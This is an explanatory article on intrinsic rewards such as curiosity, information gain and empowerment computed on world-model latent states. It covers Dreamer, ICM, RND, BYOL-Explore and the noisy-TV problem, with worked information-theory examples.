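# Curiosity, information gain and empowerment as objectives computed on the latent states of world models

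## World models, latent states and rewards an agent gives itself

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. The reward is usually extrinsic, meaning that it comes from a task people have set, such as the score of a video game or the speed of a simulated robot. An agent computes an intrinsic reward from its own model or experience, without a task score. This reward might be the size of the agent's last prediction error, or a measure of how many distinguishable outcomes its actions can bring about. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, describe an extrinsic reward as a static function of the environment, independent of the agent's past experience. Intrinsic rewards generally depend on that experience, which explains much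 of their odd behaviour.

Many recent agents compute such rewards from a world model, a learned model that predicts what follows from the agent's actions. Camera images are large and full of irrelevant detail, so these models mostly predict a compressed vector, called the latent state, instead of pixels. What a reward computed from latent states favours depends on how the model produces them.

### How a latent world model works

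Dreamer is a series of agents that learn a world model and then practise inside it. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) tested the third version on more than 150 tasks with a single configuration. That version was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human data or a staged curriculum. Dreamer's world model is a recurrent state-space model, a design that *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced for an earlier agent, PlaNet.

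The model carries two vectors from one time step to the next: a deterministic memory $h_t$ and a stochastic state $z_t$. Together they make up the latent state. Write $x_t$ for the observation at time $t$ and $a_{t-1}$ for the action that preceded it. One step of the model then consists of three operations, where the sign $\sim$ means "drawn at random from":

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) \qquad \text{(memory)}$$

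$$\hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t) \qquad \text{(latent prior)}$$

$$z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t) \qquad \text{(latent posterior)}$$

The function $f$ is a recurrent neural network that updates the memory using the last latent state and the last action. Another network uses only this updated memory to produce the latent prior, a probability distribution over the next stochastic state. When the observation arrives, the encoder combines it with the memory to produce the latent posterior, the distribution over that same state given the observation. Suppose a robot pushes a cup towards the edge of a table. The memory holds the cup's earlier position and the push. The prior might put some probability on the cup still standing and some on the cup being on the floor. Once the camera image shows where the cup is, the posterior concentrates on one of the two.

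In the PlaNet work, Hafner and colleagues compared a latent state that has both deterministic and stochastic parts with versions that have only one, and found both parts crucial for successful planning. A purely deterministic model can represent only one future, and a planner easily exploits its inaccuracies. A purely stochastic model has trouble carrying information over many steps. It could in theory learn to set the randomness of some components to zero, but the optimization may not find that solution.

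Dreamer trains the model on batches of observation, action and reward sequences that the agent recorded earlier. A decoder reconstructs each observation from the latent state, and two other predictors estimate the reward and whether the episode continues. The errors in these outputs make up one part of the training loss. The rest consists of two terms that measure the gap between prior and posterior as a KL divergence (defined below). The first pulls the prior towards the posterior, which trains the model to predict. The second, with a tenth of the weight, pulls the posterior towards the prior, which makes the latent states easier to predict.

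That second pull could lead the encoder to discard everything about the image, which would make the states perfectly predictable but useless. To prevent this, Hafner and colleagues switch off both KL terms whenever the divergence falls below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), so that training then concentrates on reconstruction and the other predictions. They also mix 1% of a uniform distribution into both the prior and the posterior, so that no outcome has probability zero and the divergence stays bounded.

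Once the world model can predict, the agent can practise without acting in the environment. An imagined rollout begins at a latent state taken from stored experience. A policy network, the actor, picks an action. The model updates its memory and, with no real observation to encode, draws the next stochastic state from the prior. Repeating these steps gives a sequence of latent states and predicted rewards. DreamerV3 uses a prediction horizon of 16 steps, and a second network, the critic, estimates the rewards beyond it. The actor learns to choose actions with high predicted returns.

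PlaNet had no actor, so it searched for an action after each new observation. It sampled many candidate action sequences, scored them in latent space and refitted its sampling distribution to the best ones. *Dream to Control* (2019) introduced the first Dreamer, which replaced that search with a policy learned in imagined rollouts. Both agents select behaviour that scores well inside the model, so errors in the model can lead to wrong behaviour until the agent gathers real data that corrects them.

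### Training without a task

The reward in this setup need not come from a task. One reason to replace a task's reward is that there may be no task yet. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) addresses the need to collect new data for every new task. Its agent explores an environment once, without task rewards, and then uses the resulting data and model for later tasks. Another reason is that a task may exist but rarely give a reward. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, as Aubret and colleagues explain, a reward comes only after a long sequence of particular actions. An agent that explores by adding random noise to its choices almost never reaches one, so it has nothing to learn from.

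On this view, the purpose of an intrinsic reward is to gather data for learning a useful model. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*. They compared 24 intrinsic objectives on the same Dreamer backbone, letting each agent explore without task reward and then measuring how well policies trained inside the resulting models performed on actual tasks. Across 25 simulated control tasks, with a million exploration steps, many objectives matched an agent that had received the task reward. In Craftax, a game of gathering resources and crafting tools, the best objective reached 51% of the task-trained agent's score after five million exploration steps.

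Pretraining still helped in Craftax. After 500,000 further steps with the task reward, the best pretrained agent scored 15.8, against 5.9 for an agent trained from scratch. Training from scratch took about 3.1 million steps to reach the same level. But many of the 24 objectives gave no benefit over random exploration in this game, including some that had helped in the control tasks. Intrinsic reward therefore looks like a good way to build world models, but the benefit of any particular reward has to be shown separately.

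The training loop of Plan2Explore, the agent of Sekar and colleagues, which rewards disagreement among several predictors, shows where the reward comes in:

1. Train the world model on all stored experience.
2. Train whatever extra networks the intrinsic reward needs, on the same experience.
3. Train an exploration policy in imagined rollouts, using the intrinsic reward in place of a task reward.
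4. Run that policy in the real environment, add the new experience to the store, and return to step 1.

The reward acts only in step 3. Keller and colleagues enforce this in their version by blocking the gradients that would let the intrinsic reward alter the world model's training loss, so the reward can change the model only by changing which experience the agent collects. Other agents add the intrinsic reward to the task reward and train a single policy on the sum. Latyshev and Panov (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this biases the original task, since the best policy for the sum may not be the best policy for the task.

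Step 3 also restricts what the reward can be. An imagined rollout has no camera images and therefore no latent posterior, so the agent can't compute a reward that compares a prediction with the actual outcome. Keller and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring imagined transitions, in which the next latent state comes from the model's prior. Sekar and colleagues also objected that an agent can compute a reward that needs the real outcome only after it has visited a place, when what was novel there may no longer be. They wanted a quantity that the agent could estimate before going.

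Most intrinsic rewards change as the agent learns, unlike a game score. Sekar and colleagues note that once the agent has visited certain states and trained on them, the reward for returning to them falls. This pushes the agent towards new states, but it also makes learning harder, because the policy's own success keeps changing the reward it is trained to maximize. How far the reward falls depends on the formula. A reward for ignorance should vanish when there is nothing left to learn, but a reward for influence over the environment can stay high forever, because learning exactly what an action does doesn't reduce its effect.

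### Measuring uncertainty in bits

The formulas in this field use a few quantities from information theory. The most basic is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to what happened. It is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. As *Leveraged Learning* (2026) notes, the result of a fair coin toss carries 1 bit, and an answer already considered certain carries none. One reason for using the logarithm is that it makes information from independent events additive, as *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) observes.

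Entropy is the average surprisal of a random quantity $X$ over everything it might turn out to be:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads three times in four has 0.81 bits, because it is somewhat predictable.

The KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution $q$ lies from another, $p$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \parallel p) = \sum_x q(x)\log_2\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

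The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions is zero only when they are identical. If a prior gives heads and tails a probability of 1/2 each, and a posterior gives heads 3/4 and tails 1/4, the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior is 0.19 bits. Swapping the two gives 0.21 bits, so formulas for intrinsic reward must state the order.

Mutual information is the amount that one quantity reveals about another, on average:

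$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

Here $H(X \mid Y)$ is the entropy that remains in $X$ after one learns $Y$. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight, and a witness reports the result correctly three times in four. The entropy is 1 bit before the report and 0.81 bits after it, so the mutual information between coin and report is 0.19 bits. This matches the KL divergence above because each report moves the probabilities from 1/2 each to 3/4 and 1/4, and mutual information always equals the average KL divergence of the updated distribution from the original one.

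These tools can separate two kinds of uncertainty that look identical to an outside observer. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment and remains no matter how much data is collected, while epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data would remove it. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds in classifiers, distinguishes them by noting that someone who knew the true distribution exactly would have only aleatoric uncertainty.

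A small example gives the arithmetic. A drawer holds one fair coin and one coin with two heads. An agent takes one of them at random and is about to toss it. The chance of heads is 3/4, so the entropy of the toss is 0.81 bits in total. If the agent knew which coin it held, the remaining entropy would be 1 bit for the fair coin and 0 for the other, or 0.5 bits on average. That half bit is aleatoric. The other 0.31 bits are epistemic, and repeated tosses will remove them. In general, for an outcome $Y$ and an unknown $W$,

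$$\underbrace{I(Y;W)}_{\text{epistemic}} = \underbrace{H(Y)}_{\text{total}} - \underbrace{H(Y \mid W)}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

Sekar and colleagues use this identity with the next encoded image as $Y$ and the parameters of the best possible dynamics model as $W$. $W$ can also be the present state of the world, which the agent observes only incompletely. Information gain is the expected reduction in uncertainty about some stated unknown, and *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the term covers both uses.

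The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty can shift. *JUCAL* adds that measuring additional features can reduce uncertainty that had seemed irreducible. A coin toss is random to an agent that sees one small image per second but might be fairly predictable to one with a high-speed camera. What counts as noise for an agent with a world model therefore depends partly on what its observations and latent state contain.

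### Four rooms

A toy environment helps show how the rewards differ. An agent can enter any of four rooms, each with a lamp or a television in it. Its latent state represents whether a lamp is on or off and which picture a television is showing. The agent "knows" something if its world model assigns the correct probabilities.

| Room | Contents | What the agent knows |
|---|---|---|
| A | Two buttons and a lamp. One button turns the lamp on, the other turns it off. | Which button does which. |
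| B | Two buttons and a lamp, with the same wiring as in A or the reverse. | That one button turns the lamp on and the other off, with even odds on which is which. |
| C | A television that shows one of 16 pictures at each step, drawn at random with equal chances, whatever the agent does. | That the draw is random, and the chance of each picture. |
| D | A television and a remote control with 16 buttons, each of which brings up its own picture. | Which button brings up which picture. |

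Rooms A and B contain the same equipment and differ only in what the agent's model has already learned. In B there are two hypotheses about which button turns on the lamp. A single press rules one out, because if the lamp is on after the agent presses the left button, that button is the one that turns it on. From then on, B is just like A. Rooms C and D offer the same number of pictures, and the agent's model is correct in both, but the agent chooses what appears on the screen only in D. Room C is a simple version of what the literature calls a noisy TV, a source of endless unpredictable observations from which the agent learns nothing.

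### Where the ideas came from

The ideas of rewarding an agent for learning and for influence both predate deep learning. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) defined curiosity as "the desire to improve a predictor of the reactions of an environment" and called that predictor a world model. He objected that controllers with world models often gathered their training data by random search, which wasted time on parts of the world that they already modelled well or where improvement was unlikely.

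An earlier scheme of Schmidhuber's, which Schmidhuber (2010) dated to 1990, rewarded the controller whenever the world model's prediction was wrong. As the model improved in some region, the reward there dwindled and the controller moved on, an effect that the 1991 paper calls boredom. The same paper identifies a flaw in the scheme. Prediction errors never stop in a partly random environment, so the controller keeps collecting reward where the model cannot improve.

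Schmidhuber's remedy was to add a module that learns how reliable the world model's predictions are, and to reward changes in that reliability. Any sensible reinforcement learning algorithm could maximize this reward. The experiments used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation. They covered only one small artificial world with 100 states, but it mixed random and deterministic reactions, which is still a difficulty for the field. The model's error on the deterministic reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random search.

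Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005, in *Empowerment*, while working on a different question. They wanted a utility function that would suit any organism or robot, so that nobody would need to design one for each case. They noticed that many specific goals involve having more options. Sugar gives a bacterium more time and more places to go, money gives a person more choices, and good Othello players try to keep many moves available. Counting actions would be too crude a measure of these options because different actions can have the same result. They instead treated the agent's actions as signals sent through the environment to its own sensors, and defined empowerment as the capacity of that channel, which is the largest mutual information the agent could create between its actions and what it later senses.

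In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv consider an agent that can stay put or move one cell at a time on an infinite grid. It can reach 61 cells in five steps, so its empowerment is $\log_2 61$, or 5.93 bits, wherever it stands. A fixed box blocks some paths and slightly lowers the empowerment of a nearby agent, to as little as 5.86 bits. A box that the agent can push raises it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the box's final position also depends on the agent's actions. If the agent's sensors do not register the pushable box, empowerment stays at 5.93 bits everywhere. Empowerment therefore measures only the influence that the agent can perceive, and an agent with a latent world model can perceive only what its latent state captures.

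## Prediction error in a learned feature space

The oldest of these rewards pays the agent for its model's mistakes. Schmidhuber's first scheme already worked this way, and later versions differ mainly in what the model has to predict. Most of them predict features, the numbers that an encoder $\phi$ computes from an observation. Each time the agent acts, they go through the same steps:

1. The encoder turns the current observation $x_t$ into features $\phi(x_t)$.
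2. A forward model $f$ predicts the next features from $\phi(x_t)$ and the action $a_t$.
3. The next observation arrives, and the encoder computes its actual features, $\phi(x_{t+1})$.
4. The agent receives the squared distance between the predicted and actual features as its reward.

As a formula, with a constant $\eta$ that sets the scale:

$$r_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\big\lVert f(\phi(x_t), a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \big\rVert^2$$

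If the forward model predicts the features (0.2, 0.9) and the actual features are (0, 1), the squared distance is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. With $\eta = 1$, the reward is $\frac{\eta}{2} \times 0.05 = 0.025$. The model also trains on this transition, so the reward for repeating it should shrink.

In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) rewarded their agents with the squared distance between the model's prediction $f$ and the actual next features $\phi(x_{t+1})$. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) start from surprisal, $-\log p(\phi(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t, a_t)$, and show how the two are related. If the model's prediction is a Gaussian centred on $f$ with a fixed variance $\sigma^2$, its surprisal is the squared distance divided by $2\sigma^2$, plus a constant. Squared error is therefore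 the surprisal of a model that is equally confident in every prediction. Such a model can't represent that some outcomes are harder to predict than others.

### Why not predict pixels?

If the encoder passes the image through unchanged, the prediction error counts every pixel equally, whether or not it matters to the agent. Pathak and colleagues give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. The agent can't predict where each leaf will be, so the error stays high and the agent keeps watching, although the leaves don't affect it.

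Suppose an image has 1,764 pixels, with brightness between 0 and 1. Leaves cover 800 of them, and the model is off by 0.1 on each, for a total squared error of 8. In the same image, a four-pixel key unexpectedly disappears. Even if the model is completely wrong about those pixels, they add only 4. The leaves therefore produce twice as much reward as the key, and they produce it again at the next step.

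Burda and colleagues compared pixels with three kinds of features on Atari games and Super Mario Bros., using agents that received no game score and no signal that an episode had ended. Pixel prediction did badly across these environments. They suggest that a good model of pixels is hard to learn and that small irrelevant details may dominate its errors. They say a feature space should be compact, so that prediction is manageable; sufficient, so that it keeps what is important; and stable, so that the reward doesn't change merely because the features did. None of the options they considered clearly has all three properties.

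### Features that identify the agent's action

Pathak and colleagues wanted features that cover what the agent can control and what can affect it, and nothing else. Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) trains the encoder on a second prediction task, in which an inverse model receives the features of two consecutive observations and predicts which action the agent took between them. Leaves moving in the wind don't help distinguish a left turn from a right turn, so the training doesn't push the encoder to represent them.

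The intrinsic curiosity module (ICM) was tested in VizDoom, a 3-D game in which the agent had to find a vest in a map of nine rooms. The task gave a reward only when the agent found the vest. When the agent started 270 steps away, it failed without curiosity but learned the task with either pixel curiosity or ICM. At 350 steps, the pixel agent never succeeded, while the ICM agent reached a perfect score in two of its three runs. When white noise replaced 40% of the image in the 270-step task, the ICM agent still scored perfectly, but the pixel agent did much worse.

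The inverse task doesn't quite meet the requirements Pathak and colleagues set. An approaching car driven by someone else can affect the agent, but the inverse model can usually infer which way the agent turned without information about the car, so the encoder may discard that information. Burda and colleagues note that inverse-dynamics features may leave out important things the agent can't immediately influence.

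### Fixed random features

The encoder can also be a neural network with random weights that are never trained. This takes much less compute and keeps the features fixed, and it worked surprisingly well. In the same study, agents curious about random features collected more game reward than a randomly acting agent in 70% of the Atari games, close to the 75% for inverse-dynamics features. Burda and colleagues point out that game score is only a proxy for exploration.

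Learned features had an advantage when the game's appearance changed. Agents trained on one level of Super Mario Bros. and then on another. The earlier training helped agents with either kind of features when the new level looked similar, but it helped only the agent with inverse-dynamics features when the colour scheme was different. Burda and colleagues call this result promising and say it needs testing in more environments.

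Random network distillation (RND) uses a random network differently. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, drop the forward model altogether. A fixed random network $g$ maps each observation to a vector, and a second network $\hat g$ trains to reproduce that vector from the same observation:

$$r_t = \big\lVert \hat g(x_{t+1}) - g(x_{t+1}) \big\rVert^2$$

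The prediction error does not depend on the action or the previous observation. Neural networks usually do better on inputs similar to those they trained on, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar observation. In a small test with images of handwritten digits, the error on a given digit fell as the training data included more examples of it.

In random network distillation (RND), the prediction target is a deterministic function of the observation, and the predictor network can represent it. Randomness in what happens next therefore can't keep the error high for an observation the network has already learned. On Montezuma's Revenge, RND reached a mean score of 8,152, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human. A version that predicted the random features of the next observation from the current observation and action scored 400, because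 it became stuck on a source of randomness in the game.

RND is only a loose measure of how new an observation looks. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) objects that its reward is a distance without clear units, and that how fast it falls with repeated visits depends on the details of network training. The reward also depends on the predictor learning imperfectly. A sufficiently powerful optimizer might find a predictor that copies the random network on every possible input, including observations the agent has never made, and the reward would then be zero everywhere. Burda and colleagues raise this objection and answer that ordinary gradient training didn't generalize that far in the digit test. Their defence is reasonable in practice, but it means the reward depends as much on how networks train as on what the agent knows.

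### Latents that predict their own future

*BYOL-Explore* (Guo, Thakoor and colleagues, 2022) trains the encoder and the world model on a single loss, the error in predicting future latents, and reuses that loss as the reward. It has no inverse model, decoder or permanently fixed target.

A recurrent network summarizes the past observations and actions. From this summary, and knowing only which actions follow, the model predicts the latents of several future observations: up to eight steps ahead in Atari, and ten in a set of 3-D tasks. The targets come from a second encoder, whose weights are a slow-moving average of the first one's. At each training step the second encoder moves 1% of the way towards the first. For a predicted vector $\hat y$ and a target $y$, the loss is

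$$\ell = \left\lVert \frac{\hat y}{\lVert \hat y\rVert} - \mathrm{sg}\!\left(\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}\right)\right\rVert^2$$

where sg, for "stop-gradient", means that training treats the target as a constant. Both vectors have length 1 after the division, so only their directions matter and the loss lies between 0 and 4. The reward for reaching an observation adds up the errors of all the earlier predictions of it. Guo and colleagues divide this sum by a running estimate of its standard deviation. They can also subtract a running average and set negative results to zero, so that the agent concentrates on the parts of the environment that it predicts worst.

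BYOL-Explore added this reward to the task reward in the ten Atari games that are hardest to explore. On a scale where human performance is 100 and each game's score is capped at that level, it averaged 93.6. RND averaged 78.3 and ICM 57.4, which was below the 63.4 of an agent with no intrinsic reward. The eight 3-D tasks require an agent to find and use objects in a set order, and earlier agents had needed human demonstrations to make progress on them. BYOL-Explore did well on five of these tasks and beat humans on four, while RND and ICM got no positive score on most of them.

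Freezing the target encoder at its random starting weights cut the Atari average to 6.8. Guo and colleagues conclude that learned targets are vital. But in their comparison, RND also predicted fixed random features and scored far higher, so random targets alone can't explain the low score. One possible explanation is that, because the policy shares its encoder with the world model in this design, a poor prediction target damages the features the policy uses as well as its reward.

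The conclusion of the BYOL-Explore paper limits the method's success to environments with "fairly deterministic dynamics". A successor, BYOL-Hindsight, tries to remove the part of the prediction error that comes from chance.

### The latent state of a Dreamer model

An agent built on Dreamer already has a latent state, so it can skip the separate encoder. In *InDRiVE*, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) computed the ICM and RND errors on the latent state of agents in CARLA, a driving simulator. They trained the agents for 500,000 steps in one town without task reward, then froze them and tested them on set routes in that town and a second one.

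The ICM agent completed 62.6% of its drives in the first town and 48.6% in the second. The RND agent completed 68.6% and 55.8%, and an agent that sought disagreement among several predictors completed 75.7% and 73.2%. This test ran the exploration policies themselves, which were trained without a reward for staying in lane, although leaving the lane ended the episode. The results may therefore reflect each agent's driving behavior more than the quality of its world model.

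In a second test, which is more informative about the model, Khanzada and Kwon froze the world model and trained a policy on lane following for 10,000 steps. Success rates in the new town were 79.6% for ICM, 95.0% for RND and 93.7% for disagreement. Dreamer, trained on the task reward for all 510,000 steps, reached 89.0%. Error in predicting the next latent was the weakest of the three intrinsic rewards in this test, which used one simulator and a single pair of towns. Latent prediction error did better in Keller and colleagues' comparison of 24 objectives, where predicting Dreamer's latent directly gave an average gain of 17.7%, against 12.8% for ICM with its additional learned features.

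When prediction error is computed on Dreamer's latent states during an imagined rollout, the target features come from the world model's own prior, so the reward measures how far two learned models differ. This reward can direct the agent towards places where it lacks data, but it isn't checked against real observations until the agent goes there.

### Failures that need no noise

Prediction error is notorious for attracting agents to random events. It can also go wrong in a completely deterministic world.

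The reward can also change because the features drift during training. Suppose an encoder represents a closed door by the number 1, and the forward model has learned to predict this exactly. Further training changes the encoder so that a closed door becomes 2. Until the forward model catches up, it still predicts 1, and the agent earns a reward for looking at a door it had already learned to predict. Some change in the reward is unavoidable because the forward model has to learn, but the change caused by drift is an artefact. Dividing rewards by their running standard deviation, as both Burda's and Guo's groups do, corrects the overall scale but not an error that has grown for doors and shrunk for everything else.

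Freezing the encoder removes the drift. *Fixed β-VAE Encoding for Curious Exploration in Complex 3D Environments* (2021) pretrains an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, and keeps it fixed while the curious agent explores. Finding suitable images for pretraining is difficult. Burda and colleagues observe in the large-scale study that an agent acting randomly collects mostly views from near its starting point, and that features learned from those views may not suit what it finds later.

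Collapse is a more drastic failure. If the encoder trains to reduce the forward model's error, it can do so without learning anything about the world. Shrinking all features to a tenth of their size cuts the squared error to a hundredth. Mapping every observation to the same vector brings it to zero, and with it the reward. Each design above has some protection against this:

- In ICM, the encoder learns from the inverse model's loss alone, as *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) explains. That paper lets the forward loss train the encoder too, and relies on the inverse task to prevent collapse, because constant features would make actions impossible to identify.
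- Dreamer has to reconstruct the image from its latent state, which constant latents would make impossible.
- BYOL-Explore compares vectors of length 1, so shrinking them gains nothing. All of them could still point the same way, and the protection against that is the slow-moving target. Guo and colleagues offer an intuition for why this works: the first targets are random features, predicting them teaches the encoder something about the future, and the target encoder gradually takes this over.

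Random features can't collapse through training, but they can carry little information about the input from the start. In the RND paper, Burda and colleagues warn that the random network's outputs may hardly vary if observations aren't normalized, so they rescale each input dimension.

An agent can also run out of reward too early, because the reward fades once the agent can predict everything within its reach, even if there is more to learn elsewhere. Pathak and colleagues trained a curious agent on the first level of Super Mario Bros. and moved it to the third, where it covered an average distance of 319 without further training. After 1.5 million more training iterations on curiosity alone, it covered only 97.5. The agent could hardly ever get past a certain point in the third level and had learned to predict everything before it, so almost no reward remained and its policy slowly deteriorated.

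### Large actions and the DySCOVER study

The size of the agent's own movements also biases the prediction error. When a robot arm swings hard, the camera image and its latent state change a lot. Larger changes usually allow larger errors, so the raw error rewards big movements whether or not they are informative.

Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to See through Action*, describe this problem and a correction. Their system, DySCOVER, controls a simulated robot arm and hand in front of a fixed camera. It trains an autoencoder on the camera images and a recurrent world model that predicts the next latent. The policy learns only from intrinsic rewards: one for images that the autoencoder reconstructs badly, and one for the world model's error $e_t$. The correction replaces that second reward with

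$$\bar r_t = \max\!\left(0,\ \log\frac{e_t + \epsilon}{b_t + \epsilon}\right)$$

where $b_t$ is the error that a small, slowly updated network expects for this latent state, action and history, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant for numerical stability. Suppose a hard swing usually gives an error of 0.10 and does so again, while a small push that usually gives 0.01 now gives 0.02. The raw reward is five times as high for the swing. The corrected reward is zero for the swing and $\log 2$, about 0.69, for the push.

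Zarifis and colleagues tested whether this leads the robot to collect better images for training its own vision. After 10 million steps, they measured the autoencoder's error on 3,000 separate images of the robot in random positions.

| How the robot chose its actions | Reconstruction error (mean squared, × 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|
| At random | 4.08 |
| Reconstruction reward only | 3.24 |
| Raw prediction error only | 3.12 |
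| Reconstruction reward and raw prediction error | 3.02 |
| Reconstruction reward and corrected prediction error | 2.77 |

The corrected version ended 14.5% below the baseline, which used the reconstruction reward alone, and matched the baseline's final result after only about 4 million steps. Over three repetitions, the standard deviation was 1.8% of the mean for the baseline and 4.1% for DySCOVER. The 14.5% improvement is therefore much larger than the variation between runs, but the 3.7% improvement from raw prediction error alone is not. With a different robot arm, the improvement was 9.5%.

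Zarifis and colleagues then put objects in the scene and trained for another million steps. DySCOVER's error was 24% lower than the baseline's on the parts of the image showing the robot and 17% lower on the objects. The largest displacement of an object averaged 17.9 cm with DySCOVER and 12.2 cm with the baseline.

The evidence on large actions is weaker, consisting of example runs in which the raw reward produced strong, jerky movements and the corrected reward produced smoother ones. The experiments were all in simulation and mainly measured image reconstruction, so it is still unclear whether the resulting features help a robot with a task.

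### Surprisal in the four rooms

In the four rooms, the latent state contains the lamp or the picture, the features are stable, and the model assigns the correct probabilities, so none of these defects affects the reward from prediction error.

| Reward | Room A (known buttons) | Room B (unknown wiring) | Room C (random television) | Room D (television with remote) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 0 bits | 1 bit at the first press, then 0 | 4 bits at every step | 0 bits |

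In A and D the agent knows what each button does, so the outcome has probability 1 and a surprisal of zero. In B the first press has two equally likely results, so its surprisal is $-\log_2 \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$ bit, and the result reveals the wiring. In C each picture has probability 1/16, which gives $-\log_2 \tfrac{1}{16} = 4$ bits. The model in C cannot improve, so the reward never falls. Over 100 steps the agent receives 400 bits of reward in C without learning anything, but only 1 bit in B, the only room with anything left to learn.

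Squared error gives rewards that follow the same pattern but differ in size. Suppose the features have one number for each possible outcome, set to 1 for the outcome that occurs and 0 for the rest. The best prediction in B is then (½, ½), and its squared distance from the outcome is ½. In C the best prediction is 1/16 for every picture, and the squared distance is 15/16. The reward per step in C is four times the reward for the first press in B when measured in bits, but less than twice as large when measured in squared error.

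The choice of features can change where the agent gets reward. ICM's encoder may leave out the picture in C because it carries no information about the agent's action, in which case the reward there would disappear. RND would reward the agent in C only until it had learned the 16 pictures. But it would give no reward for the first press in B if the agent had already seen the same lamp both on and off, because no single image shows the unknown wiring.

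## The noisy-TV problem

The agent in room C keeps receiving 4 bits per step although its model is already correct. In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues make the general point that if transitions are random, even an agent with a perfect model receives an expected reward equal to the entropy of the transition, so it seeks out the transitions with the highest entropy. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment in which a curious agent watches a randomly changing television indefinitely.

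### Surprisal is information gain plus noise

Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) prove in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* that expected surprisal is the sum of two quantities, only one of which concerns learning. They assume that the environment's rules stay fixed, that the next state depends only on those rules, the current state and the action, and that the model makes exact Bayesian predictions.

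Write $\theta$ for the unknown rules, $s$ for the next state, and $h$ for everything the agent has seen and done so far, including the action it has just taken. In room B, $\theta$ is the wiring. The agent gives each possible set of rules a probability $p(\theta \mid h)$ and predicts the next state by averaging over them:

$$p(s \mid h) = \sum_\theta p(\theta \mid h)\, p(s \mid h, \theta)$$

The average surprisal of the outcomes, with the agent's own probabilities as weights, is the entropy $H(s \mid h)$. As with the two coins, that entropy splits into an epistemic part, which is the mutual information between the next state and the rules, and an aleatoric part, which would remain if the agent knew the rules:

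$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[-\log p(s \mid h)]}_{\text{expected surprisal}} = \underbrace{I(s;\theta \mid h)}_{\text{information gain}} + \underbrace{H(s \mid h,\theta)}_{\text{noise entropy}}$$

The table shows a check of this identity for rooms B and C, and for a version of B with a faulty lamp. One time in four, that lamp does the opposite of what the button should make it do.

| Situation | Expected surprisal | Information gain | Noise entropy |
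|---|---|---|---|
| Room B, first press | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Room B, later presses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Room C, every step | 4 bits | 0 | 4 bits |
| Room B with a faulty lamp, first press | 1 bit | 0.19 bits | 0.81 bits |

The first press in B earns the same reward whether or not the lamp is faulty, although the agent learns five times as much from the working lamp. With the faulty lamp, the agent needs many presses to become sure of the wiring. Together they can give it at most 1 bit of information, because it started with only 1 bit of uncertainty about the wiring. The noise adds 0.81 bits to the reward on every press, or about 811 bits over 1,000 presses.

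In the long run, then, an agent that maximizes surprisal earns the most reward by going wherever the noise entropy is largest and staying there, even if it still has things to learn elsewhere. A squared-error reward has the same flaw, except that it draws the agent to the largest noise variance. In the earlier four-room calculation, the ½ in room B came entirely from not knowing the wiring, and the 15/16 in room C came entirely from the random draw.

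Elmoznino and colleagues rewarded agents for surprisal in three noisy environments. In one, the agent chose where to measure an unknown function, and measurements were much noisier in some areas than in others. The agent's reward rose during training while its estimates of the function got worse, and they ended up less accurate than those of an agent that chose points at random.

Another environment was Mastermind, a game of guessing a secret code of coloured pegs from feedback on each guess. In the ordinary game, the surprisal agent did about as well as one trained directly on the task. In the noisy version, each game had one colour that was replaced with a random colour whenever it appeared in a guess, before the feedback was computed. The surprisal agent then did worse than random guessing. The same happened in Alchemy, where the agent must work out how potions transform stones. A surprisal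 agent is rewarded for seeking out the noise, whereas a random agent runs into it only by chance. Agents rewarded for learning progress coped with the noise in all three environments.

These results assume that the model predicts nearly as well as possible. If a model's predictions $\rho$ differ from the Bayesian ones, expected surprisal has a third term, $\mathrm{KL}(p \parallel \rho)$, which measures the model's own errors. This term shrinks only if the model can learn to correct them. Burda and colleagues similarly note that a poor learning algorithm, missing observations, or a model that is too simple can cause the same problem in an environment with no true randomness. A television that displays the output of a good pseudorandom number generator follows a fixed rule, but no ordinary network will learn that rule.

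### From white noise to a TV in a maze

In a 1991 paper, Schmidhuber objected to rewarding errors in random environments. He also described a second difficulty, that some parts of an environment follow rules too complex to learn easily while others are simple. An agent that should start with the easy parts needs some estimate of how hard each part will be to learn. Schmidhuber considered the two problems related because both require the agent to learn something about the effects of further learning.

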